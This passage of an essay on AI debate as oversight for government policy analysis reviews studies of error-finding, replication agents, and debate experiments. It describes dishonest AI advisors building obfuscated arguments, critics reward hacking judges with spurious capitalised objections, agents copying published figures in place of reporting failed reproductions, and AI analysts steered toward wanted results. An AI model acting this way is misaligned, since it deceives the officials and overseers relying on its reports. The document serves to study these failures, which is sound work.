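At 500 words a page, a 1,000-page government report is half a million words long, which an AI system can read in full. The honest advisor could inspect every line, and a doubly-efficient debate would then expose any false line.

If everything that supported a policy report's conclusion were on the page, length alone would not protect a bad argument from an honest opponent. But a policy report cites data, computer code and expert judgement, and the reasons for trusting them are mostly outside the report. For example, whether "workers breathe 40 parts per million on average" is true depends on which factories let the inspectors in, what the instruments recorded and which readings an analyst threw out.

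*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) gives an example of how much a published study can leave out. AI agents tried to reproduce a study based on international surveys from 1996 and 2006, and some of their results differed from the published ones. Four data-preparation choices appeared in neither the study nor its supplement. One concerned household income in the 1996 survey, where the value 999,996 meant that the person had not answered. Another was how to group each survey's education codes into three categories. The original researchers' archived code recorded all four choices. Without it, each agent had to guess, and their defensible guesses changed the number of people in the analysis by up to about 1,000.

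*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) likewise attributes failed reproductions to unstated choices about missing values, which people to include and how to transform variables. A government can remove much of this problem by publishing its data and code, but the data still depend on how people collected them, and the code often contains numbers that somebody simply judged reasonable. If an expert panel put employers' compliance at 80 percent, the analysis may give the figure without a derivation.

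Sometimes the advisor can open the document a report cites for a claim but still miss that it does not support the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether language models noticed bad legal citations. The models caught nearly all the citations to the wrong case. When the citation named the right case but the wrong passage, they caught between 36.5 and 60.6 percent in court opinions and between 51.5 and 82.7 percent in legal briefs. They often accepted a passage because it was on the same topic. A policy report that cites the right study for something it does not show would be hard to catch for the same reason.

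### How well AI systems find errors

A reviewer can read every line of an analysis and still miss an error on the page. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a test built from 83 published papers containing 91 errors that the original researchers had admitted and that led to a correction or retraction. The errors included faulty proofs, duplicated images and numbers that disagreed between a table and the text. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 percent of them, and only 6.1 percent of the problems it reported matched a known error. The test excluded errors that a reader could detect only with outside data or code, which are the errors that matter most in a report based on data and code.

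Results have improved quickly since then. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) ran tests on 29 of SPOT's errors, all faulty equations or proofs in mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the 29 (55.2 percent) when it read each paper once. Google's tool found 26 (89.7 percent). It splits a paper into sections, uses more computing on the harder ones and then combines the reports.

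Google's researchers print the earlier 21.1 percent beside these figures, but that earlier figure covers all of SPOT, including the duplicated images. On equations and proofs, o3 had already found 62.6 percent when given four attempts. The two teams also graded answers differently, as Jayaram and colleagues acknowledge. Their test still shows that a more thorough search can find many flaws that a single reading misses. In one paper, the tool rejected a false claim by constructing a counterexample. That can work in mathematics, but an advisor cannot construct a counterexample to a claim about what factory workers breathed in a past year.

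Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, came closer to policy work by planting errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics, the branch of statistics that economists use. They changed equations, claims, reasoning and experimental designs. The best combination of reviewing software and model, which used GPT-5.5, found 71.6 percent of the planted errors, and six models together found 83.3 percent.

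The six models each found between 33 and 71.6 percent of the errors, and together they found 83.3 percent. If each had missed errors independently of the others, the group would have missed less than 1 percent instead of 16.7 percent, so the models tend to miss the same errors. A ministry that hired six advisors would gain less protection than the number of advisors suggests.

Whether a model finds an error depends on the kind of error as well as the model. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference papers, each contradicted by something else in the same paper. Two older, openly available models found 12.1 percent of them, and 22.2 percent when a sentence in the prompt told them to cross-check the numbers and figures. Without that sentence, neither model found any error that reversed the direction of a trend, for example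 by stating that accuracy fell when the tables showed it rising.

False alarms limit how much these tools can help a judge. In one part of Nguyen and colleagues' study, the GPT-5.5 system read the first ten pages of real conference papers and made about 16 comments on each of the better ones. At the same rate, it would make about 1,600 comments on a sound 1,000-page report. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) describes three models that reported "clear errors" in most of the published articles they read, and one of them did so for almost every article. An official learns very little when such a model reports errors in an analysis.

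Finding the flaw is still difficult with access to the data and code. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to work on a social science paper with its data and code. The organisers already knew of coding errors in the papers. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some had to let ChatGPT lead and could not read the paper, data or code themselves.

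| | People only | People assisted by AI | AI in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the chosen results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The average team missed 85 percent of the errors that the organisers knew about. The AI results are out of date, because the events took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but the result for people is more informative. Trained researchers had the full materials and knew they were looking for mistakes, yet they missed most of them in a working day. An honest advisor with a week before a vote may have more time, but the flaw in an obfuscated argument will probably be harder to find than ordinary coding errors in a paper.

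### When one failed step is enough

Policy arguments are often less fragile than mathematical proofs. A good case for a rule may rest on several studies, and if one is wrong, the rest still support it. Barnes and Christiano accept that a judge can rely on such an argument. They think random checks are enough when the argument is small, or when it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

Random checks work so differently in the two cases because the number of flaws differs. If one of the solvent argument's 64 leaves is false, a judge would have to check 58 at random to have a 90 percent chance of finding it. Ten checks give a 16 percent chance, and the next table shows how that chance rises if the conclusion can be wrong only when several leaves are false.

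| False leaves among 64 | Chance that ten random checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 84% |

The dishonest advisor therefore wants an argument whose conclusion depends on every step. Such arguments are weaker than they appear. If a judge is 99 percent sure of each of 64 steps, and mistakes in them are independent, the chance that all 64 are right is 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53 percent. To be 90 percent sure of the conclusion, the judge would need to be more than 99.8 percent sure of every step. If mistakes tend to occur together, as they may in a real analysis, the chance that all the steps are right is higher than 53 percent and could be as high as 99 percent.

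Lines of evidence that look separate can also share a source. Three estimates of the solvent's harm may all use the same exposure survey, so a fault in the survey would affect all of them. An official who treats the estimates as independent would give the survey too much weight.

The argument is also fragile because most government decisions are yes or no, while the estimates behind them can vary continuously. The closer an estimate is to the point where the decision changes, the smaller the mistake needed to reverse the decision. The solvent limit's threshold is 55 cases. With an estimate of 300, the decision could stay the same despite several large mistakes. With an estimate of 90, halving the figure would reverse the decision, and with an estimate of 60, almost any mistake could.

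### Checks from outside the argument

Besides listening to advisors argue about an analysis, officials can test it by having someone re-run the calculations, asking another expert or trying the policy on a small scale.

Re-running the calculations takes little effort and is worth doing. The New York Times (2026) reported that when researchers ran the original code for 143 papers, about 9 percent of the results were completely different from the published ones, and another 14 percent were only roughly the same. AI agents are now good at this work. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents 221 tasks from 54 papers, after leaving out studies whose own materials did not work properly. Claude Code got 93.4 percent right and Codex 62.1 percent.

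But re-running an analysis repeats its assumptions. If somebody doubled the readings in the exposure survey before the data reached the model, the code will give 90 cases every time. Judging whether a paper's findings hold up against its data and code is also harder than running the code. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) tested agents on that task in social science, and the best scored only 36.6 percent. Those agents are older than the ones Alizadeh and colleagues used, so progress in the models explains part of the gap.

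A check is also less independent if the checker knows what result to expect. Alizadeh and colleagues' tests of Claude Code and Codex included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing, and both agents recognised all ten. When the agents could also read the published paper, Claude Code's score on these tasks fell to 63.3 percent and Codex's to 90 percent. The agents tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that they could not reproduce it. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but a ministry runs the same risk if it gives an AI checker a report with the headline figure on its first page.

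Asking a second expert may only add another long argument. If one economist's model predicts a gain and another's predicts a loss, the official has to judge why they differ, which is the question the advisors were already disputing. A trial in a few factories gives a different kind of evidence, but a disease that takes 20 years to develop will not show up before the vote.

The most helpful checks are ones a non-expert can follow to the end. The complete registry showing 50 cases a year would be one. When an official has such a check, the dishonest advisor's 64 leaves no longer matter.

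### Distrusting every long argument

An official who knows about obfuscated arguments might refuse to rely on any long argument whose conclusion depends on every step. That would stop dishonest advisors from winning with such arguments, but the official would also reject honest arguments with the same structure, as Barnes and Christiano warned.

If the official initially thinks the solvent analysis is equally likely to be sound or to have one false leaf, ten random checks that find nothing wrong raise the chance that it is sound to only 54 percent. To reach 90 percent, the official would have to check 57 leaves and find them all true. An official who required 90 percent confidence after ten checks would therefore always reject the analysis, even if it were sound.

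Rejecting a sound analysis can forgo a large benefit, as the solvent figures show. The limit gains $350 million a year if the analysis is right and loses $100 million if it is not. With a 54 percent chance that the analysis is right, approving the limit is worth about $144 million a year on average, and approval is the better choice at any chance above about 22 percent. Where a mistake would do far more harm than the policy could do good, refusing is the better choice by the same calculation. But the official has to rely on the advisors for the size of the gain and loss, and a dishonest advisor could make approval look worthwhile by overstating the benefit.

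If officials distrust long analyses in general, a dishonest advisor could switch to a short argument, such as that no worker at one well-run factory has fallen ill in five years, which an honest rival would need 40 steps to answer. Distrust also favors the existing policy, since a proposed change usually needs a written justification and leaving things alone usually does not.

If developers trained advisors on verdicts of this kind, wrong verdicts could lead the advisors to make more mistakes. Lechner and colleagues studied systems that learn only from a judge's verdicts on debates. They constructed problems in which the best system makes a fixed number of mistakes, d, when every verdict is right. When k verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes grows with d multiplied by k for every system, so each extra wrong verdict can cause many mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples,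 the learner's error rate can settle near the rate of wrong labels. These problems are deliberate worst cases, and nobody knows how often training on real debates resembles them.

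## What an official without expertise can judge

An honest advisor can lose a debate over a flawed analysis in two ways. Either nobody finds the flaw, as happens with an obfuscated argument, or the advisor finds it but the official does not recognise it as a flaw. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge, here the official, sees it as one.

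Two invented versions of the solvent case show the difference. In the first, the medical study counted cases over two years, and the dishonest advisor reported them as one year's cases. The honest advisor points to the words "over 24 months" at the top of a table, and the official halves the figure. In the second, the study's researchers adjusted for smoking in a way that doubled the apparent effect of the solvent. The honest advisor explains the mistake correctly, and the dishonest advisor replies that the adjustment is needed to reveal the effect. The estimate is twice the true figure in both versions, and the honest advisor knows why, but the official can confirm the error only in the first, by reading the table.

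An official can accept a correct objection only if the honest advisor finds the flaw and the official recognises it. If the advisor found the flaw in half of all debates and the official recognised it in 60 percent of those, the official would accept a correct objection in 30 percent of debates. Better advisors would find more flaws, but officials might not recognise a larger share of them. An official can also wrongly accept an objection to a sound step.

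The physics debates of 2019 and 2020 are still the main evidence that capable opponents can fail to find a flaw. Later experiments mostly used short debates in which one side defended a true answer that it probably knew or could look up. When judges in those experiments chose the wrong answer, the most likely reason is that they heard the right argument and did not accept it.

### Experiments up to 2024

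Many early experiments asked judges questions about a long text that they could not read in full. In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not help people answer such questions. Michael and colleagues got better results in 2023 by letting the debaters quote from a text that the judge could not see. Judges did better with two rival debaters than with consultancy, in which a single advisor argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recounts that many of the judges' errors in consultancy arose because the advisor obscured the relevant evidence.

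*Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (2024) repeated the hidden-text design with language models as debaters, and human judges reached up to 88 percent accuracy. When judges heard from only one advisor, they agreed with it more often and became less accurate as the advisor got stronger.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used weaker AI systems as judges and also covered mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Debate may therefore have helped in the earlier experiments mainly because an opponent could produce a decisive quotation. An official would similarly benefit when the honest advisor can open a survey and read out a line. Debate is less clearly helpful when the official already has the page but cannot tell whether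 the method it describes is sound.

### Claims on which people already have views

Officials rarely come to a debate without an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19 to test judges with strong prior beliefs. From 650 candidates they chose 34 people with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics. The 121 claims came from a set that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones.

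Each judge first gave a verdict and a confidence rating, then heard either one GPT-4o advisor arguing for a randomly chosen answer or two arguing opposite sides. Sessions had three rounds and lasted about 11 minutes. Judges could ask questions, and the advisors had scientific sources to cite.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes a larger experiment with 507 people in five conditions. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the judges started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The judges read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of at most 100 words.

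| Experiment | Accuracy before and after one advisor | Accuracy before and after two rival advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, 68 judges | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, part of 507 judges | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Debate improved accuracy in both experiments, but afterward the judges were still wrong in 30 percent of cases in one and 42 percent in the other. The 16-point gain in the larger experiment overstates the benefit of debate, because the judges who read a debate happened to start out less accurate than those who heard one advisor. The two groups ended about nine points apart, and with roughly a hundred people in each, that difference could be due to chance.

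A single advisor helped judges only when it argued for the truth. According to figures from Rahman and colleagues, judges ended with the correct answer in about 84 percent of sessions when the advisor argued for the truth and in about 37 percent when it argued for the falsehood. Just over half of the judges who started with the correct answer gave it up after an advisor argued against it. This happened less often with a second advisor. Judges with mainstream beliefs switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 percent of sessions with one advisor and 8.6 percent with two.

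Debate corrected 61.5 percent of the wrong answers that judges had held with low confidence, but only a third of those they had held with strong confidence. A minister who has publicly promised a policy is probably more like the confident judges.

Rahman and colleagues also had two AI models classify how the advisors tried to persuade. Emotional appeals and flattering stories were rare. The most common tactic, presenting conflicting evidence, appeared in about two-thirds of the debates. Single advisors used it in 43 to 48 percent of the sessions where they argued for a false answer and 52 to 56 percent of those where they argued for a true one. A judge could therefore learn little about whether an answer was true from seeing an advisor cite evidence for it.

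Judges' confidence was a better guide, though an imperfect one. In the larger experiment, people who had read a debate were right 61.3 percent of the time. The 27.6 percent who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time. Rahman and colleagues found that judges were overconfident after both kinds of session, most of all when they were more than 80 percent sure.

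Officials often decide in committees, and the larger experiment compared several ways of combining individual judgements. A majority vote among people who had each read the debate was right 62.5 percent of the time, up from 43.1 percent before the debate. Giving more weight to confident voters raised this to 65.3 percent. Groups of two to four people also talked for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator, but this did not improve their accuracy, which was 63 percent before the discussion and 62 percent after.

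These experiments tested whether people accept a true answer to a short factual question, not whether they can judge a long analysis. The researchers who ran the larger one acknowledge that their questions were hard because of their subject and did not require many steps of reasoning. An obfuscated argument depends on having many steps. Neither experiment narrowed the dispute to the kind of small technical question that ends a recursive debate, so neither shows how well a non-expert would decide one.

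### When the judge knows what the system recommends

A minister usually learns what the department's analysis recommends before hearing any objection. This encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which the judges knew that an AI system was usually but not always correct. The questions came from contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language.

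In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions after talking to GPT-3.5, which was right on three of the four. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Participants reached 71 percent accuracy, less than the 75 percent they would have scored by always accepting the model's own answer. Those who had read both arguments scored 73 percent and the others 69, a difference the planned tests could not distinguish from chance. The arguments did help on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but its result fits the 2024 results with AI judges, which also did better with an opposing argument when the system they oversaw was mistaken.

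Judges had much more time in the second study. Each of 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also received a list of points worth checking, written by GPT-4. Where GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought at least one point on the list would probably lead a non-expert towards the truth. Freelancers with the list were right 73 percent of the time, those without it 74 percent, and GPT-4 75 percent. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

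This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the case of an official who is pointed towards a flaw and misses it. The comparison is loose because most of the points on each list were unhelpful and no advisor stressed the one that mattered. In a debate, an honest advisor could have said which point to check first and explained what the official would find there.

More able or better-motivated judges may not solve the problem. In the first study, people with better numeracy scores were only slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match), and the chance of a £6 bonus made no significant difference. According to *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, even trained judges give too much weight to the first number they hear (anchoring), show hindsight bias and make errors in statistical reasoning. A figure of 90 prevented cases at the top of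 a summary could anchor how an official judges everything the honest advisor says later.

### When AI judges benefit from a critic

Researchers increasingly use AI systems as judges because this lets them run thousands of debates cheaply and compare each verdict with a known answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model from the same family decided whether the solution was correct. The paper compared this setup with a single advisor that chose its own solution and then defended it.

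Debate helped in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, mostly because judges stopped approving wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings where debate made no difference, the judge summarised the critic's objection as testimony and did far less checking of its own.

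Their later account, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), adds mathematics problems. This time debate raised accuracy by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in five of eight pairings, and the small gains in the other three could be chance. Even where debate helped, the judges relied heavily on the critic. One judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues think these judges were mostly rubber-stamping the critic's opinion.

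Trusting whichever advisor objects works well if that advisor is honest. In these experiments the critic was free to agree with the solution, so nobody had the job of misleading the judge. A reader of the later account objected that this was closer to assisted grading than to debate, and the researchers accepted that it was not adversarial. An official who followed the same rule would do badly if a dishonest advisor took the critic's place.

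Weak judges may do better when advisors work to resolve their disagreement than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two AI advisors worked through their disagreement step by step until they reached a consensus, which the judge then checked. The weakest judges gained 6.3 percent on average with this procedure, while stronger ones lost about 3 percent. The procedure depends on both advisors trying to settle the disagreement, and an advisor defending an answer it believes to be false has no reason to do so.

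### Objections with nothing behind them

A critic that gains from every rejection has a reason to object even when nothing is wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of training critics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one AI system scores another's answers, and the second learns to earn higher scores. Reward hacking is learning to earn higher scores without doing the task any better.

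The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, using a weaker Gemini model, kept fixed during training, as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. When the researchers added a critic, trained at the same time to convince the judge that the answer was wrong, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed there.

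| Source of the training score | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge who also reads a critic | 74.7% |
| Automatic check against the correct answer | 77.3% |

These gains required limiting the critic to 150 words or fewer. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote much longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour longer text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title, report that accuracy collapsed in these runs. Even with the limit, the critic pointed out real mistakes but mixed them with bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject a solution because of its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate will probably produce this behaviour unless something restrains the players. They also admit that a word limit can keep a critic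 from explaining a subtle flaw properly. A ministry that capped objections at 150 words would face the same trade-off, since the mistake in the smoking adjustment might take a page to explain.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on easier mathematics problems in the same year. The critics in that study learned to win with harsh, spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, even though the solutions became more accurate.

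A system can learn to write correct solutions even when a judge rejects most of them, because training rewards it for doing better than it otherwise would have. Suppose the judge, worn down by the critic, accepts 30 percent of correct solutions and 10 percent of wrong ones. A correct solution is still three times as likely to be accepted, so the system learns to write correct ones.

A developer can accept this. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only the system that proposes answers and discard the critic after training, so it hardly matters to them whether the critic lies. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. A better solution-writer doesn't help an official if the verdict is wrong, because the government acts on the verdict. With the same acceptance rates, the official would reject seven in ten sound analyses.

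An honest advisor who objects to an obfuscated argument cannot name the faulty step, while a dishonest advisor attacking a sound analysis can name a specific table and call it a fatal error. An official who prefers precise objections to vague ones, which is normally sensible, would side with the wrong advisor in both cases.

False objections can also make a true one less likely to be believed. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, tested critics that could not reason privately before speaking. These critics often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them one after another before reaching a real one. By then the judge had good reason to be suspicious. If an advisor raises two false objections to the exposure survey, the official may no longer listen when it points out a real flaw in the medical study.

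### From AI judges to officials

Experiments with AI judges are useful for finding out which tactics work when advisors can practise against the same judge many thousands of times. Nobody could run that experiment on a minister, but the results would still matter for ministers if a company trained its advisor against an AI imitation of an official, or if an advisor kept learning from one department's decisions over several years.

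The same experiments give little indication of how often officials would fall for the tactics. Capital letters would probably influence a civil servant less than they influenced a small language model, but a calm accusation of statistical malpractice from a well-known firm might influence the civil servant more.

AI judges also start out more accurate than human judges. Without any assigned beliefs, most of the commercial models that judged the science and technology debates were right about 85 percent of the time or more before reading them, probably because the facts were in their training data. This left little for the debates to add. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, though that fall could be chance. Gemma 3, a much smaller model, dropped from 72.3 to 47.5. Human judges started below 50 percent and improved. An official asked about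 an unpublished exposure survey has no remembered facts to draw on, and in that respect is more like the human judges.

In the COVID-19 experiment, by contrast, AI judges were more accurate than people. GPT-4o, given a human judge's age, politics and beliefs about the disease, reached 78.5 percent accuracy after a debate, compared with 70.1 percent for the humans. Which judges gain more from debate seems to depend on the questions and on how the researchers set up the models, so a result for one kind of judge is weak evidence about another.

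The human participants differ from officials as well. They were mostly online workers who spent minutes on each question and faced no consequences for a wrong answer. An official can take a week, ask a government statistician to look at one table and refuse to decide until an advisor produces a document. The official also has a party and a budget, and has often already taken a public position. The staff and time could help the official recognise a flaw that an advisor has found, particularly if the official uses them to check the objection itself, as the more successful AI judges did. They would help much less if the advisor could not say which table to check.

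## Economic models

An official who reads an economic model's headline figure sees only the result of a long series of choices. The economist had to decide which data to use, which records to drop, what to compare and what to assume, and a different decision on any of these can change the figure.

Suppose a government is considering a tax cut that would lower the cost of employing each worker by 2 percent. The minister will approve it only if it creates at least 80,000 jobs. One advisor assumes that employment rises by half a percent when the cost of labour falls by 1 percent, and so estimates that the tax cut would raise employment by 1 percent, or 100,000 jobs in a country with 10 million workers.

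The half-percent figure comes from an earlier tax cut in one region. Economists cleaned the regional data by removing records that looked wrong or that they could not use. They then chose a specification, which is the equation they fit to the data and the comparison it makes. The model also needs parameters, which are numbers the economist supplies from elsewhere, and a structure that determines which effects it allows. Finally, the economist forecasts employment without the policy.

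| Step | Choice behind the estimate of 100,000 | Another defensible choice | Jobs if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Tax records show 10 million workers | A household survey shows 9.5 million | 95,000 |
| Cleaning | Leave out firms that opened or closed during the study | Keep them | 90,000 |
| Specification | Compare the region with the whole country | Compare it with neighbouring regions | 60,000 |
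| Parameters | Employers keep the whole tax cut | Employers pass on 40 percent of it as higher wages | 60,000 |
| Model structure | Unemployed people fill every new job | A quarter of the new jobs replace jobs at other firms | 75,000 |
| Forecast | Employment stays level until the cut takes effect | Employment falls by 10 percent first | 90,000 |

The specification, the parameters and the model structure can each bring the estimate below 80,000. The other three choices cannot do so individually, but together they bring it to about 77,000. If the advisor makes the alternative choice at all six steps, the estimate is about 21,000. An advisor could therefore defend almost any figure between 21,000 and 100,000 without stating a false number.

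### Faulty steps and defensible choices

A faulty step, such as a formula that skips some of the rows it should add up or a sum that mixes prices from different years, is wrong whatever result one hopes for. A defensible choice is one on which competent economists differ and no available fact shows who is right.

An honest advisor that finds a faulty step can show it to the official, and a recursive debate will end there. If the advisor instead objects that its dishonest rival should have compared the region with its neighbours, it can show that doing so lowers the estimate to 60,000. But the official must then choose between two reasonable comparisons, and the rival can give respectable reasons for its own comparison.

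Defensible choices can also together produce an obfuscated argument. If the tax cut will actually create 50,000 jobs, and both advisors have good reason to think that 100,000 is too high, at least one of the six choices suits this case badly, but both advisors may be unable to tell which one.

### The same data and different answers

The best-known evidence of how far analysts' choices can change a result is *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022). In this study, 161 researchers in 73 teams used the same international survey data to test whether more immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates ranged from large negative to large positive effects. The decisions that the organisers could identify in each team's work explained less than 5 percent of the variation.

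For a debate, the unexplained variation matters more than the range of estimates, because an opponent who had read a full list of one team's decisions would usually not have been able to say why its estimate differed from another's. But the teams agreed more about the conclusion than about the numbers. Only eight of 72 teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, and in a sample of 20 teams, more than half of the estimates were consistent with an effect of zero.

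*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* describes a later reanalysis by Borjas and Breznau that linked the researchers' analytic choices to their politics. Teams that opposed immigration tended to measure it by the number of immigrants living in a country, to use fewer countries and to study one survey question at a time. Teams that favoured immigration more often measured new arrivals, used more countries or combined the questions into a scale. Each choice is defensible, so an opponent looking for mistakes would have found none.

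Researchers have since repeated this kind of study with AI analysts. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data on an American stock fund and asked them to test six hypotheses, including one about whether trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars found it rose 6.1 percent a year, while agents that counted shares found it fell 4.6 percent. The choice of measure explained 95 percent of the variation between agents.

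Trading in dollars can rise while fewer shares change hands, because each share has become more expensive. An official could follow a dispute over whether trading had increased, since they would only have to decide whether the question is about dollars or shares. Other disputes were harder to trace. On whether the market had become more efficient, no single analytical choice explained more than 17 percent of the variation in results.

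The AI agents also varied less in their methods than human analysts did. All 150 fitted a trend line to the data, while 58 percent of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions calculated relative changes. Gao and Xiao think their instructions to the agents may have encouraged this uniformity. Disagreements among the agents may be easier to trace than disagreements among people, partly because the agents tried fewer approaches.

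After reading reviews by other AI systems, 42 percent of the agents changed how they measured something, but the agents' estimates remained about as far apart as before. Gao and Xiao then showed the agents the five highest-rated reports. Most agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, while most that had counted shares switched to dollars. A minister whose advisors come to agree after reading each other's work should ask what changed their minds.

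### Listing the choices

Gao and Xiao also used AI agents to examine ten published papers. One agent listed the choices the researchers could have made, another judged which were valid, and a third ran the analysis under the valid combinations. This produced 1,755 estimates at a median cost of $56 a paper.

In most papers, the direction of the effect held up better than its statistical significance, which indicates whether chance alone could easily have produced the result. In one paper, the published conclusion survived in 58 percent of the combinations that used the original definition of the outcome and in 2 percent of those that used an alternative. The published texts mostly did not mention the choices that could most easily overturn their conclusions. Five of the ten papers called a result robust when their own data did not support this.

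With a list like this, an honest advisor could show an official that the jobs estimate depends mainly on which regions the economists compared. But compiling the list requires judgement. In three of the ten papers, the agent that checked validity rejected the researchers' own main choice, and a dishonest advisor could call that agent biased. The list also cannot show the effect of a choice that nobody thought of. In one study like *AI Analysts*, according to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the choices fell outside the list its researchers had prepared, and one of those choices changed the conclusion.

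### AI analysts that look for a wanted result

A person who wants a particular figure needs time to run each version of an analysis, while an AI advisor can run hundreds. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) tested how readily AI systems would find support for a hypothesis, using 4,946 analyses run with four language models on three datasets. Some instructions were neutral, some described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, and others told the model to look for analyses that supported it.

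Telling the models to search for support for the hypothesis made much more difference than describing it as plausible or implausible, which had little effect. Depending on the data, models given the strongest instructions to search supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than models told it was implausible.

Bertran and colleagues had another AI model audit every run, with access to the complete record of the analyst's work. The auditor rejected 57 percent of the runs with the strongest instructions to search and 23 percent of those with neutral instructions. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap between the groups but did not close it. Some of the remaining analyses had reached the wanted conclusion through steps that the auditor accepted individually. An official shown a favourable selection of defensible choices would also see steps that are acceptable one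 by one.

An analyst can sometimes reach a desired conclusion without changing the estimates much. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Claude Code and Codex each analysed the immigration data 20 times under neutral instructions and 20 times under instructions to select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in two of the neutral runs and 18 of the others, although its estimates hardly changed. Codex supported it in three of the neutral runs and only five of the others.

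Claude Code did this mainly by not stating in advance what would count as support. Under the biased instructions, 12 of its 20 plans contained no such rule, and at least ten of those runs ended by supporting the hypothesis. This is not an obfuscated argument, because an opponent can expose it by quoting the estimates beside the conclusion. A ministry can also make it harder by asking each advisor to commit to a rule before seeing any results. In the tax case, the minister's threshold of 80,000 jobs is already such a rule, so a dishonest advisor would have to change the estimate instead.

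An analyst's search through many possible analyses leaves little trace in the final report. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that, in research that uses a language model as an instrument, a reader cannot tell a real discovery from a result picked from many attempts, and rerunning the reported version may give the same result. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) uses a check that would be impractical with human analysts. It replays the AI agent on resampled versions of the data to detect whether the agent chose its analysis because of the results, then corrects the reported significance. The method requires access to the agent as well as its report, and a rival advisor's company might refuse that access.

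### Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet

In May 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported in a paper that advanced economies shrank by an average of 0.1 percent a year when their public debt exceeded 90 percent of annual output. According to the LSE's *Public debt, GDP growth and austerity*, the American congressman Paul Ryan, the British chancellor George Osborne and the European commissioner Olli Rehn all cited Reinhart and Rogoff's paper in arguing for cuts in government spending.

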